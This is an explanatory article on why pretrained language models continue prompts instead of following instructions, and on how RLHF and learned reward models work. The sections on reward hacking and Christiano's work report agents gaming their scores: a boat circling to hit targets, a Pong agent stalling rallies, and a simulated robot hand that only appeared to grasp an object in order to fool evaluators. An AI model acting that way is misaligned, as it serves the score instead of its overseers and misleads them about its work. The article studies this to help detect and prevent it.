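# Why language models trained to predict text did not follow instructions, and how training on a learned reward goes wrong

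## Predicting text, following instructions and learning from a score

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots write by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers fit the network to a very large body of existing text, much of it from the web. A model that has had only this stage continues a request the way such text usually would, which often means not carrying it out. The main remedy, which researchers began to apply to large language models around 2019, is to train the model further using people's judgments. People choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices and expresses its predictions as a score, and developers then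 train the language model to raise that score. But the score is only an estimate of what people would choose, and a model can raise it without improving its answers, sometimes while they get worse.

### The next-token objective

Pretraining minimises a single number, the loss. At each position in the training text the network gives some probability p to the token that really does come next, and

loss = average of −log p(next token, given the text so far).

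With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.11 nats. For a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69 nats, and for 0.01 it is 4.6. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so minimising the loss makes the training text as likely as possible under the model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present it this way to statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

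A model gets the lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, even if that makes it less likely to do what a request asks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the line "Write a poem about rain" appears 100 times in the training text. A poem follows in 30 cases. In the other 70, the line belongs to a list of classroom exercises, and another exercise follows. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 nats at the point where they diverge. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 3.2 nats. Pretraining uses only this loss, so it favours the first model, even though the second would write the poem far more often. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, call the objective "misaligned"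 because predicting the next token of a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions.

The loss also does not depend on how much an error matters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for which they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Suppose a human summary has "Tuesday" where the model gave more probability to "Thursday", or "large" where it gave more to "big". In both cases the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the human's word, although the first mistake would misinform a reader and the second would not. The objective also makes the model give probability to every example in the data, including careless ones. Stiennon and colleagues add that performance can degrade when the model writes. In training it always predicts from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts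 from its own earlier output, which can become unlike anything in the training data.

### Base models and fine-tuned models

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It may well be able to do a task that it does not do when asked. One way to elicit the ability is with a few-shot prompt, which shows a few worked examples before the real request, so that continuing the pattern means doing the task.

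The alternative is to train the model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers, usually written by people, with the same next-token loss as pretraining. Only the text differs, in that every request is now followed by an attempt to carry it out. When the examples cover many tasks phrased as instructions, researchers call this instruction tuning.

SFT still trains the model to imitate, only with different examples, and Stiennon and colleagues were criticizing the loss used in this step. Liu and colleagues add that good example answers are expensive, and that a fixed set of them does not adapt when developers change their minds about what they want. For qualities such as tone or creativity, no single answer is the correct one. People also find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer, and the next method depends on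 that.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the successful ones more frequent. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself, which gives the probability of each response to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat its outputs as choices to grade instead of text to match, but the network itself is the same.

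The grade is the reward, a single number for how well an action turned out. In a video game, it might be the points won. For text, it usually comes once, at the end. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, rewarded each finished summary but not the individual tokens. Training then raises the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. Because this doesn't require example answers, the policy can produce responses that nobody ever wrote, including better ones. The risk is that average reward is highest when the policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores best, even if that response is strange. Next-token training, by contrast, minimizes its loss by reproducing the mixture of texts in the data.

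Sometimes a program can compute the reward, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer. This is called a verifiable reward. No such check exists for a good summary or helpful advice, so developers use a reward model, which is trained on human choices between responses to give any response a score. They usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the response a person chose tends to get the higher number. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score would not change the choices the model predicts.

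Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such choices. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, "as of my last update", and advised the user to check the latest sources because political positions change. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. This pair alone doesn't show which of those properties led to the choice. A reward model has to learn that from many thousands of pairs, and it may learn to reward a property that merely tends to accompany good answers.

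Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these methods. Developers usually start with a model trained with SFT. They sample responses from it, collect people's choices between them, train a reward model on those choices, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. They can repeat the cycle with new responses from the improved policy. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n, they sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

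### KL divergence

Reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from where it started, and researchers need a measure of how far. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the policy with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the starting model:

KL = sum over all responses of policy probability × log(policy probability ÷ reference probability).

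Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The first answer contributes 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.53, and the second contributes 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or −0.16. The sum is 0.37 nats, which is how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It would be zero if the policy had not changed, and 0.69 if the policy always gave the first answer, which is the maximum when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. The order of comparison matters, because swapping the policy and the reference model gives 0.51.

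The divergence is much larger when a policy often gives answers that the reference model almost never gives. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.9, the divergence is 5.9 nats. This is why designers of RLHF systems commonly subtract from the reward a KL penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The penalty discourages responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

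KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not in what direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Two models at the same KL divergence from their starting point may therefore have little in common.

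### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and over-optimisation

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it to control something. The short form now known as Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, whatever measure the designers choose as the reward becomes the target.

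The standard example is a boat-racing agent. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how they trained it on the video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

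This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without serving the purpose the score stands for. The learning algorithm worked correctly and maximised the score it was given. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases like the boat's, where the scoring rule is at fault, from cases where the rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug or omission in its environment to get round the task. The first kind calls for a different reward and the second for repairs to the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy because the scoring rule and the environment together define the task.

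*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its first formal definition. It compares the true reward with a proxy, the measurable stand-in used in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less. If the householder rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so an incomplete reward is not always hackable. But Skalse and colleagues prove that when the policies compared include every possible mixture of random choices, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and so useless for training. They acknowledge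 that the definition is strict, since a pair counts as hackable if a harmful switch exists, whether or not training would ever make it.

To measure over-optimisation, researchers gradually optimise a policy against a reward model and record both the reward model's score and a separate measure of true quality at each stage. At first, both rise. Later, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged.

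Imprecision in the reward model is not enough by itself to make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for high noise, so true quality improves by less than the score suggests (half as much if noise and quality have equal variance). But it still improves, however strong the selection. When true quality drops, either the noise is not normally distributed or the errors are of another kind, such as a score that stops tracking quality among unusual responses.

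Researchers do not always distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list over-optimisation, "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. But the evidence for over-optimisation differs from the evidence for a hack. Anyone who watched the boat could see the hack without a curve. A falling curve shows that the score no longer tracks quality, and someone still has to read the responses to find out what the policy is doing to get its score.

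Clark and Amodei had already suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. They also warned that a reward which a neural network extrapolates from other cases could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. A reward model is such a network, since it extrapolates from a limited set of human choices. The pretraining objective contained no term for what a user wanted, and RLHF supplied one, the reward model's estimate. Training then pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model rates highest, including some that it rates too highly.

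## 2015–2018: text generators trained to raise an automatic score

Before anyone trained a language model on human choices, several groups trained text generators to raise scores that a program could compute. Their models were recurrent neural networks, which read and write one word at a time while carrying forward an internal state. Each model did a single job, such as translating a sentence or writing a headline, so it already attempted the right task. The difficulty was getting it to do the task well, and next-word training seemed poorly suited to that.

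Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave two reasons. One was that the network continues human text in training but its own text in use, a mismatch they called exposure bias and Stiennon and colleagues later described. Earlier researchers had tried to fix this by feeding the network some of its own words during training while keeping the human sentence as the target. But if the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is still "walk", so the network learns to write "walk" twice.

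Their other reason was that researchers trained on one quantity and judged the output by another. They mostly judged translations by BLEU, the share of the output's word sequences (one to four words long) that also occur in a human translation, averaged over the four lengths and lowered if the output is too short. They judged summaries by ROUGE, a family of measures from *ROUGE* (2004) that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of shared words in the same order. Papers usually report both BLEU and ROUGE out of 100. Neither score measures grammar or truth. For example, "The minister did resign" contains four of the five words of "The minister did not resign" but means the opposite.

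### The policy gradient

Ordinary training needs to know how the loss changes when a weight in the network changes slightly. BLEU and ROUGE don't provide that, because the score of a text stays the same until a whole word changes, and then it jumps. But the average score of the texts a model produces does change smoothly, because it depends on the probabilities the model gives them:

average score = sum over all texts of p(text) × score(text).

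The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so

gradient of average score = average over sampled texts of score(text) × gradient of log p(text).

The right-hand side contains the score itself but not its gradient, so any score will do. Ranzato and colleagues used a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE, which turns the formula into a procedure:

1. Sample a complete text from the model.
2. Compute its score.
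3. Subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the score the model usually gets.
4. Raise the probability of every word in the text in proportion to the difference, or lower it if the difference is negative.

Suppose a sampled headline scores 0.5, which is 0.2 above the baseline of 0.3, and the model had given one of its words a probability of 0.2. The network computes a raw number for each word, then converts these numbers to probabilities. The update raises the chosen word's number in proportion to the margin times one minus the word's probability, or 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16. It lowers every other word's number in proportion to the margin times that word's probability. As Ranzato and colleagues point out, this is almost exactly the update used in next-word training, except that the target is a word the model itself sampled, and the score's margin over the baseline sets the size and direction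 of the step. The method is crude, because a bad word in a good headline becomes more probable along with the rest, and only many samples correct the mistake.

REINFORCE failed completely when it started from a random network, because with a vocabulary of some 10,000 words, random sentences almost never score well enough for the network to learn from them. So Ranzato and colleagues began with next-word training, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it back to the beginning. RLHF also uses imitation before reinforcement.

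### Higher scores and what readers thought of them

Their method raised the score on all three tasks they tried. ROUGE-2 for headlines went from 13.0 to 16.2, BLEU for translated talks from 17.7 to 20.7, and BLEU for image captions from 27.8 to 29.2. They concluded that it was important to optimise the metric used at test time. However, their evidence of improvement was that same metric, and one of their own comparisons cast doubt on that evidence. The headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, another measure of word overlap, while the model trained only to predict the next word scored 8.2.

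Google tested the idea with human raters a year later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an English-to-French system trained first on next-word prediction and then refined with reinforcement learning. The reward was a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences, and the objective kept a small next-word term. Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of a combination of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16, then the best published result. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 before reinforcement learning to 4.44 after it. Human translations averaged 4.82.

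Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU did not match quality as people perceive it. Google's neural system had beaten an older phrase-based one by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning should have raised ratings by about 0.14 points, which would be hard to detect with 500 sentences. The test therefore gives no sign that reinforcement learning helped, but it can't rule out a small benefit. Google left the step out of its experiments on production data, citing doubt about whether it improved translations or "simply the BLEU metric".

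The harm was clearest in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained three versions of a network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail news articles. All three were trained to predict the next word. One had no further training, another went on to train on ROUGE-L alone, and the third went on to train on a weighted sum of the ROUGE-L objective and the next-word loss. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which version had produced it.

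| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The highest-scoring version was by far the least readable and the worst at capturing what mattered in the article. Its typical fault was ending a summary with several broken sentences. A summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix began well and then broke down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the next-word model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

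Adding back the next-word loss repaired the damage, and the combined version was rated best of the three. The paper's abstract is a little misleading because it credits both the 41.16 score and the favourable human ratings to "our model", when they belong to different versions.

Other researchers also took readability into account. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the mixed loss in all its reinforcement experiments to keep the summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the model that Paulus and colleagues had trained only on ROUGE from its comparison because that model's summaries read badly.

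### Was the score at fault, or the training?

ROUGE was a weak guide to the quality of a single summary. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared several versions of it with human ratings of five summaries per article and found correlations of only about 0.26 to 0.30. Fewer than half of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were also rated good by people. A score that correlates weakly with human ratings can still be good enough to rank whole systems, because errors average out over thousands of texts. It is much less safe as a training target, because the policy gradient pushes the model towards whichever texts the score overrates. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human choices was a better target than ROUGE.

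Training on a better score could produce better text. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained an image-captioning model to raise the sum of two newer measures, one meant to keep captions faithful to the image and the other to keep them fluent. Human raters strongly preferred its captions to those of the same model trained on next-word likelihood or on the standard metrics.

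Some researchers also suspected the training method. A pretrained network puts most of its probability on a few words, so its samples seldom include the better alternatives that REINFORCE is supposed to find. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) argued that this would make training very slow, and showed that training tended to make already probable words even more probable. Some of the BLEU gains might therefore have had little to do with what the reward measured. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) responded with experiments in which BLEU rose without this effect and low-ranked words moved up in rank. It also found again that the choice of reward mattered.

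*BLEUBERI* (2025) successfully used BLEU as the reward for training modern language models to follow instructions, comparing each response with one or more reference answers. On four benchmarks, the results were about as good as those from SFT or from reinforcement learning with a reward model. BLEU agreed with reward models best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. The language models it trained were far more fluent to begin with than the networks of 2017, which may partly explain why the same kind of score did less harm. The early failures are therefore evidence against optimizing hard for a weak score, but they don't prove that word overlap can never serve as a reward.

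### Sequence Tutor: staying near the pretrained model

Wu and Paulus restrained their models by continuing to train them on human text. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, instead used a KL penalty, with the pretrained network as the reference model. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and described their work as the first to use it for improving a pretrained sequence model. The policy maximises

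average reward ÷ c − KL(policy, pretrained model),

where c sets the balance: a larger c makes the reward count for less. At each step this amounts to giving the policy

reward ÷ c + log p − log π,

where p is the pretrained model's probability for the chosen token and π is the policy's own. The log p term makes choices expensive if they were rare in the training data. The −log π term favours keeping several options open. Without it, the best policy would always make the same choice in the same situation.

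Their main test was on melodies. They pretrained a network on tunes from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then wrote a reward from textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key, repeating short motifs and not playing the same note over and over. They used the penalty because they knew these rules were an incomplete account of good music. In the pretrained network's output, 63 per cent of notes were in excessively repeated runs. Training on this reward cut that share to almost zero in all three variants of the method, and raised the share of notes belonging to a motif from 6 per cent to between 69 and 76 per cent.

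For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained another network on the rules alone. The pretrained model assigned that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what it would assign, on average, to random choices among the 38 possible actions at each step. All three restrained variants kept more of what the pretrained model had learned from real songs.

Listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, preferred all three variants to the pretrained network. But the listening test left out the rules-only network, so the ratings show that the method improved on pretraining but not whether the penalty improved the music. And one of the two variants listeners liked most used only the log p term, not the full KL penalty.

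A second experiment, in which a model generated drug-like molecules as strings of characters, showed a limit of the KL penalty. The model could exploit the reward by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule "N", or a long chain of carbon atoms, so the researchers had to add penalties for both. Even then, the trained model favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30 to 36 per cent, but a measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though it was part of the reward. Carbon was very common in the training data, so the pretrained model gave it high probability and the KL penalty did little to discourage it.

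### Christiano et al.: learning the score from people

All these rewards were formulas that somebody had written. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) instead had people supply the reward by comparing examples. Researchers had learned rewards from people before, but in much simpler settings. The paper's tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, with no text.

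Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned to raise its predicted reward. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from those choices. If R is the sum of the predicted rewards over a clip, the model's prediction is

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(R of A) ÷ (exp(R of A) + exp(R of B)).

If two options have equal total rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher option's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and chess ratings work similarly. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

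On most tasks, simulated robots trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The Atari agents used 5,500 comparisons per game, and their results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback outscored one trained the same way on the game's own score, because people rewarded progress towards passing a car before the agent had passed one. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level. Each human-feedback result came from a single run, so the differences between games are somewhat uncertain.

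The method was most useful where nobody had a good formula for the reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

The learned reward could fail too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the aim. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The researchers prevented this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent changed. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations to the method in *Reward learning from human preferences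 and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They likewise saw persistent reward hacking only when they stopped updating the reward model with new feedback.

New human feedback did not help when the evaluators were mistaken. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and more comparisons from the same view would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

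## 2019–2021: why GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued a request and did not carry it out

The text generators of 2015–2018 each did a single job, so users didn't have to tell them which job to do. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), yet it could summarise, translate and answer questions in a rudimentary way. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with a very similar design and 175 billion parameters. Because one model could now do many jobs, users needed a way to specify which job they wanted. The obvious way was to write an instruction, but this often didn't work.

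Ouyang and colleagues published two clear examples of GPT-3 failing to follow a request. They asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing assignments, also in French, about a child who ends up inside a story of the gods, a young man's adventure in a distant age, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. They also gave GPT-3 a short function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what the list C was for. It produced four options labelled A to D, as in an exam paper, but didn't choose one, and none of them explained the purpose of the list.

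Both outputs are poor replies but plausible continuations of the prompts, because writing assignments often come in lists and a question about code often has four answer options printed below it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour, but did not select among the outputs. They report that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

### An instruction as evidence about the document

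As the poem about rain showed, a base model follows the frequencies in its training text. An instruction is therefore evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

Suppose the prompt is "Write a story about a frog". Then

P(story follows) = sum over kinds of document of P(kind, given the prompt) × P(story follows, given that kind).

The figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of document | Probability, instruction alone | Probability, with worked examples | Chance that a story follows |
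|---|---|---|---|
| List of writing exercises | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Forum thread | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Instruction followed by its answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

With the instruction alone, the probability of a story is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.19. The model therefore fails to write a story about four times out of five, even though it nearly always writes one when the document calls for it.

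A few-shot prompt changes how likely each kind of document is. Suppose that a few instructions, each followed by its story, are 40 times as likely to appear in a document of instructions and answers as in a list of exercises, and 30 times as likely as in a forum thread. Bayes' rule then multiplies the three starting probabilities by 1, 4/3 and 40 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives 0.12 for the list of exercises, 0.08 for the forum thread and 0.8 for the document of instructions and answers. The probability of a story rises to about 0.78. The last column has not changed, so the whole increase comes from the change in the document probabilities.

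The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of sorting the training text into document types. It doesn't require the network to contain anything like a list of those types.

### Writing a request as the start of a document

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues expected a model to learn tasks from web text because people demonstrate tasks there without meaning to. For example, they found articles that quoted a French phrase and then translated it into English. A model needs some ability to translate to predict the English. To use that ability, a user has to supply a text in which a translation comes next.

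Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 translate by giving it examples instead of a request. Each example was a line with an English sentence, an equals sign and the French version, and after the last one came a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 did poorly, scoring 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 into English. But the researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

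To get summaries from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles and kept the first three sentences the model wrote next. The cue is short for "too long; didn't read", and people on Reddit and other forums write it before a summary of their own post. The average of three ROUGE scores was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98. The cue changed what GPT-2 wrote, but by this measure the summaries were hardly better than random extracts, and they often confused details such as how many cars were in a crash. The researchers called performance without task-specific training "far from use-able" in practice.

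A test called LAMBADA shows how a model can predict text well and still give the wrong kind of answer. The task is to predict the last word of a passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have come next but could not have ended the sentence. When the researchers blocked a list of common linking words, accuracy rose from 52.7 to 63.2 per cent. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, pointed out that an ordinary language model is given no sign that the missing word is the last one. Its solution was to present the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and first show the model some examples with their answers.

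The table shows GPT-3's percentage accuracy on LAMBADA and three tests of general knowledge. The network's weights were the same throughout.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |

On WebQuestions the examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score, putting it between two 11-billion-parameter models that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task, which scored 37.4 and 44.7. The examples did not contain the answers to the new questions, so GPT-3 must already have had much of the knowledge. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text, so some of the gain may come from showing the model what form of answer the test accepts. On LAMBADA a single example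 lowered the score, perhaps because one is too few to establish the pattern.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its pretraining data. Recognition is enough for the document account. They also remarked that an instruction without examples can be unfairly hard even for people. A person who is asked for "a table of world records for the 200m dash" might reasonably wonder what to put in it.

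Users adapted by writing the beginning of the text they wanted. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an essay and types its opening words, "This is a 1000 word essay on...", rather than asking the model to write one. Because GPT-3's users therefore seldom submitted instructions, Ouyang and colleagues paid contractors to write the ones they needed to train the first InstructGPT models. To make GPT-3 a fair baseline, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before a user's instruction, and a reward model was used to pick the winner. The winning text helped considerably, but raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time.

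Anthropic took the approach furthest in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before each user's message. A helpful answer is the likely continuation of a question in such a document. Askell and colleagues left models with no prompt out of their tests with human raters, because such models would have been very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. They had presumably learned from other text how such a character tends to act.

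Askell and colleagues also explained why prompting a model with a text differs from fine-tuning it on the same text. A prompt supplies the beginning of one document, while fine-tuning changes how likely the model treats different documents as being in general. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. Fine-tuning the model on that list instead makes it give a higher probability to similar lists, but doesn't make it predict that a new text will begin with 64.

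### Whether larger models did better

Larger models predict text better, but the document account gives no reason to expect this alone to make them follow instructions. Even a perfect predictor would only match the 19 per cent in the frog example. Greater skill helps mainly when the document is already the right kind. In the invented example, raising the 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.004 to the chance of a story with the instruction alone, and 0.032 with the few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of giving examples often grew with model size. They suggested that larger models are better at learning from a prompt, which could also be true.

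Lin, Hilton and Evans tested a related prediction about truth in *TruthfulQA* (2021), where they distinguished two causes of false answers. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication, and a better predictor should make fewer such mistakes. Other false answers are common in the training text, so a better predictor should give them more often. Lin and colleagues called these "imitative falsehoods" and wrote 817 questions to provoke them, on topics from law to superstition.

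One question in the TruthfulQA benchmark was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model replied, "You smash a mirror." The largest replied that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest models in each family tested were generally the least truthful. The best result came from giving the largest GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It then answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access.

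Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437 of the final 817. They then wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. This selection probably made GPT-3 look worse, but it can't easily explain the results for GPT-Neo/J, a separate family with different training data, whose largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the trend either, because larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same wording patterns.

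The scoring also favoured models that said little, because it counted "No comment" as truthful, and larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models still did worse in a multiple-choice version, where models could not decline to answer. The effect therefore seems real for the models of 2021, though its size depends on how one measures truthfulness.

Askell and colleagues found that the prompt mattered here too. With their assistant prompt trained into the model, larger models seemed to become more accurate than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, reversing the trend. In other experiments, a prompt containing TruthfulQA's own questions and answers helped much more. They concluded that the benchmark's problem "is not a difficult alignment challenge on its own". Lin and colleagues had suspected that such examples would make a model look more truthful than it would be in ordinary use, and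 had designed the test to be taken without them. Both views can be right, because the model could give many more true answers than it gave by default, but a user with a new question has no set of similar questions and answers to put in the prompt.

Two further results from Askell and colleagues fit the same pattern. Without the assistant prompt, an automatic detector found more toxic language in the output of larger models, but with the prompt, toxicity appeared to fall as models grew. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters.

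Scale helped much less with negated instructions, which are more unusual. For *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) wrote an ordinary and a negated version of each instruction for nine multiple-choice datasets. In one pair, the model had to choose "the appropriate ending" of a sentence in the ordinary version and "an inappropriate ending" in the negated one. They tested GPT-3 and OPT, another family of language models, at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the ordinary instructions but worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed at about 50 per cent.

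A model that picks the same answer under both instructions scores exactly 50 per cent on average, because the right choice under one is a wrong choice under the other. It loses a point on the negated version for every point it gains on the ordinary one. The falling scores therefore show that the wording of the instruction had little effect at any size while the models got better at finding the sensible answer, not that larger models understood negation less well. We would expect this if web text seldom contains a request for a wrong answer followed by a wrong answer.

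Jang and colleagues similarly conjectured that large models treat the rare negating word as something like a grammatical error, but they did not test this. They also gave part of the test to three 13-year-olds, who scored on average 31.3 points higher than the models did with the best method.

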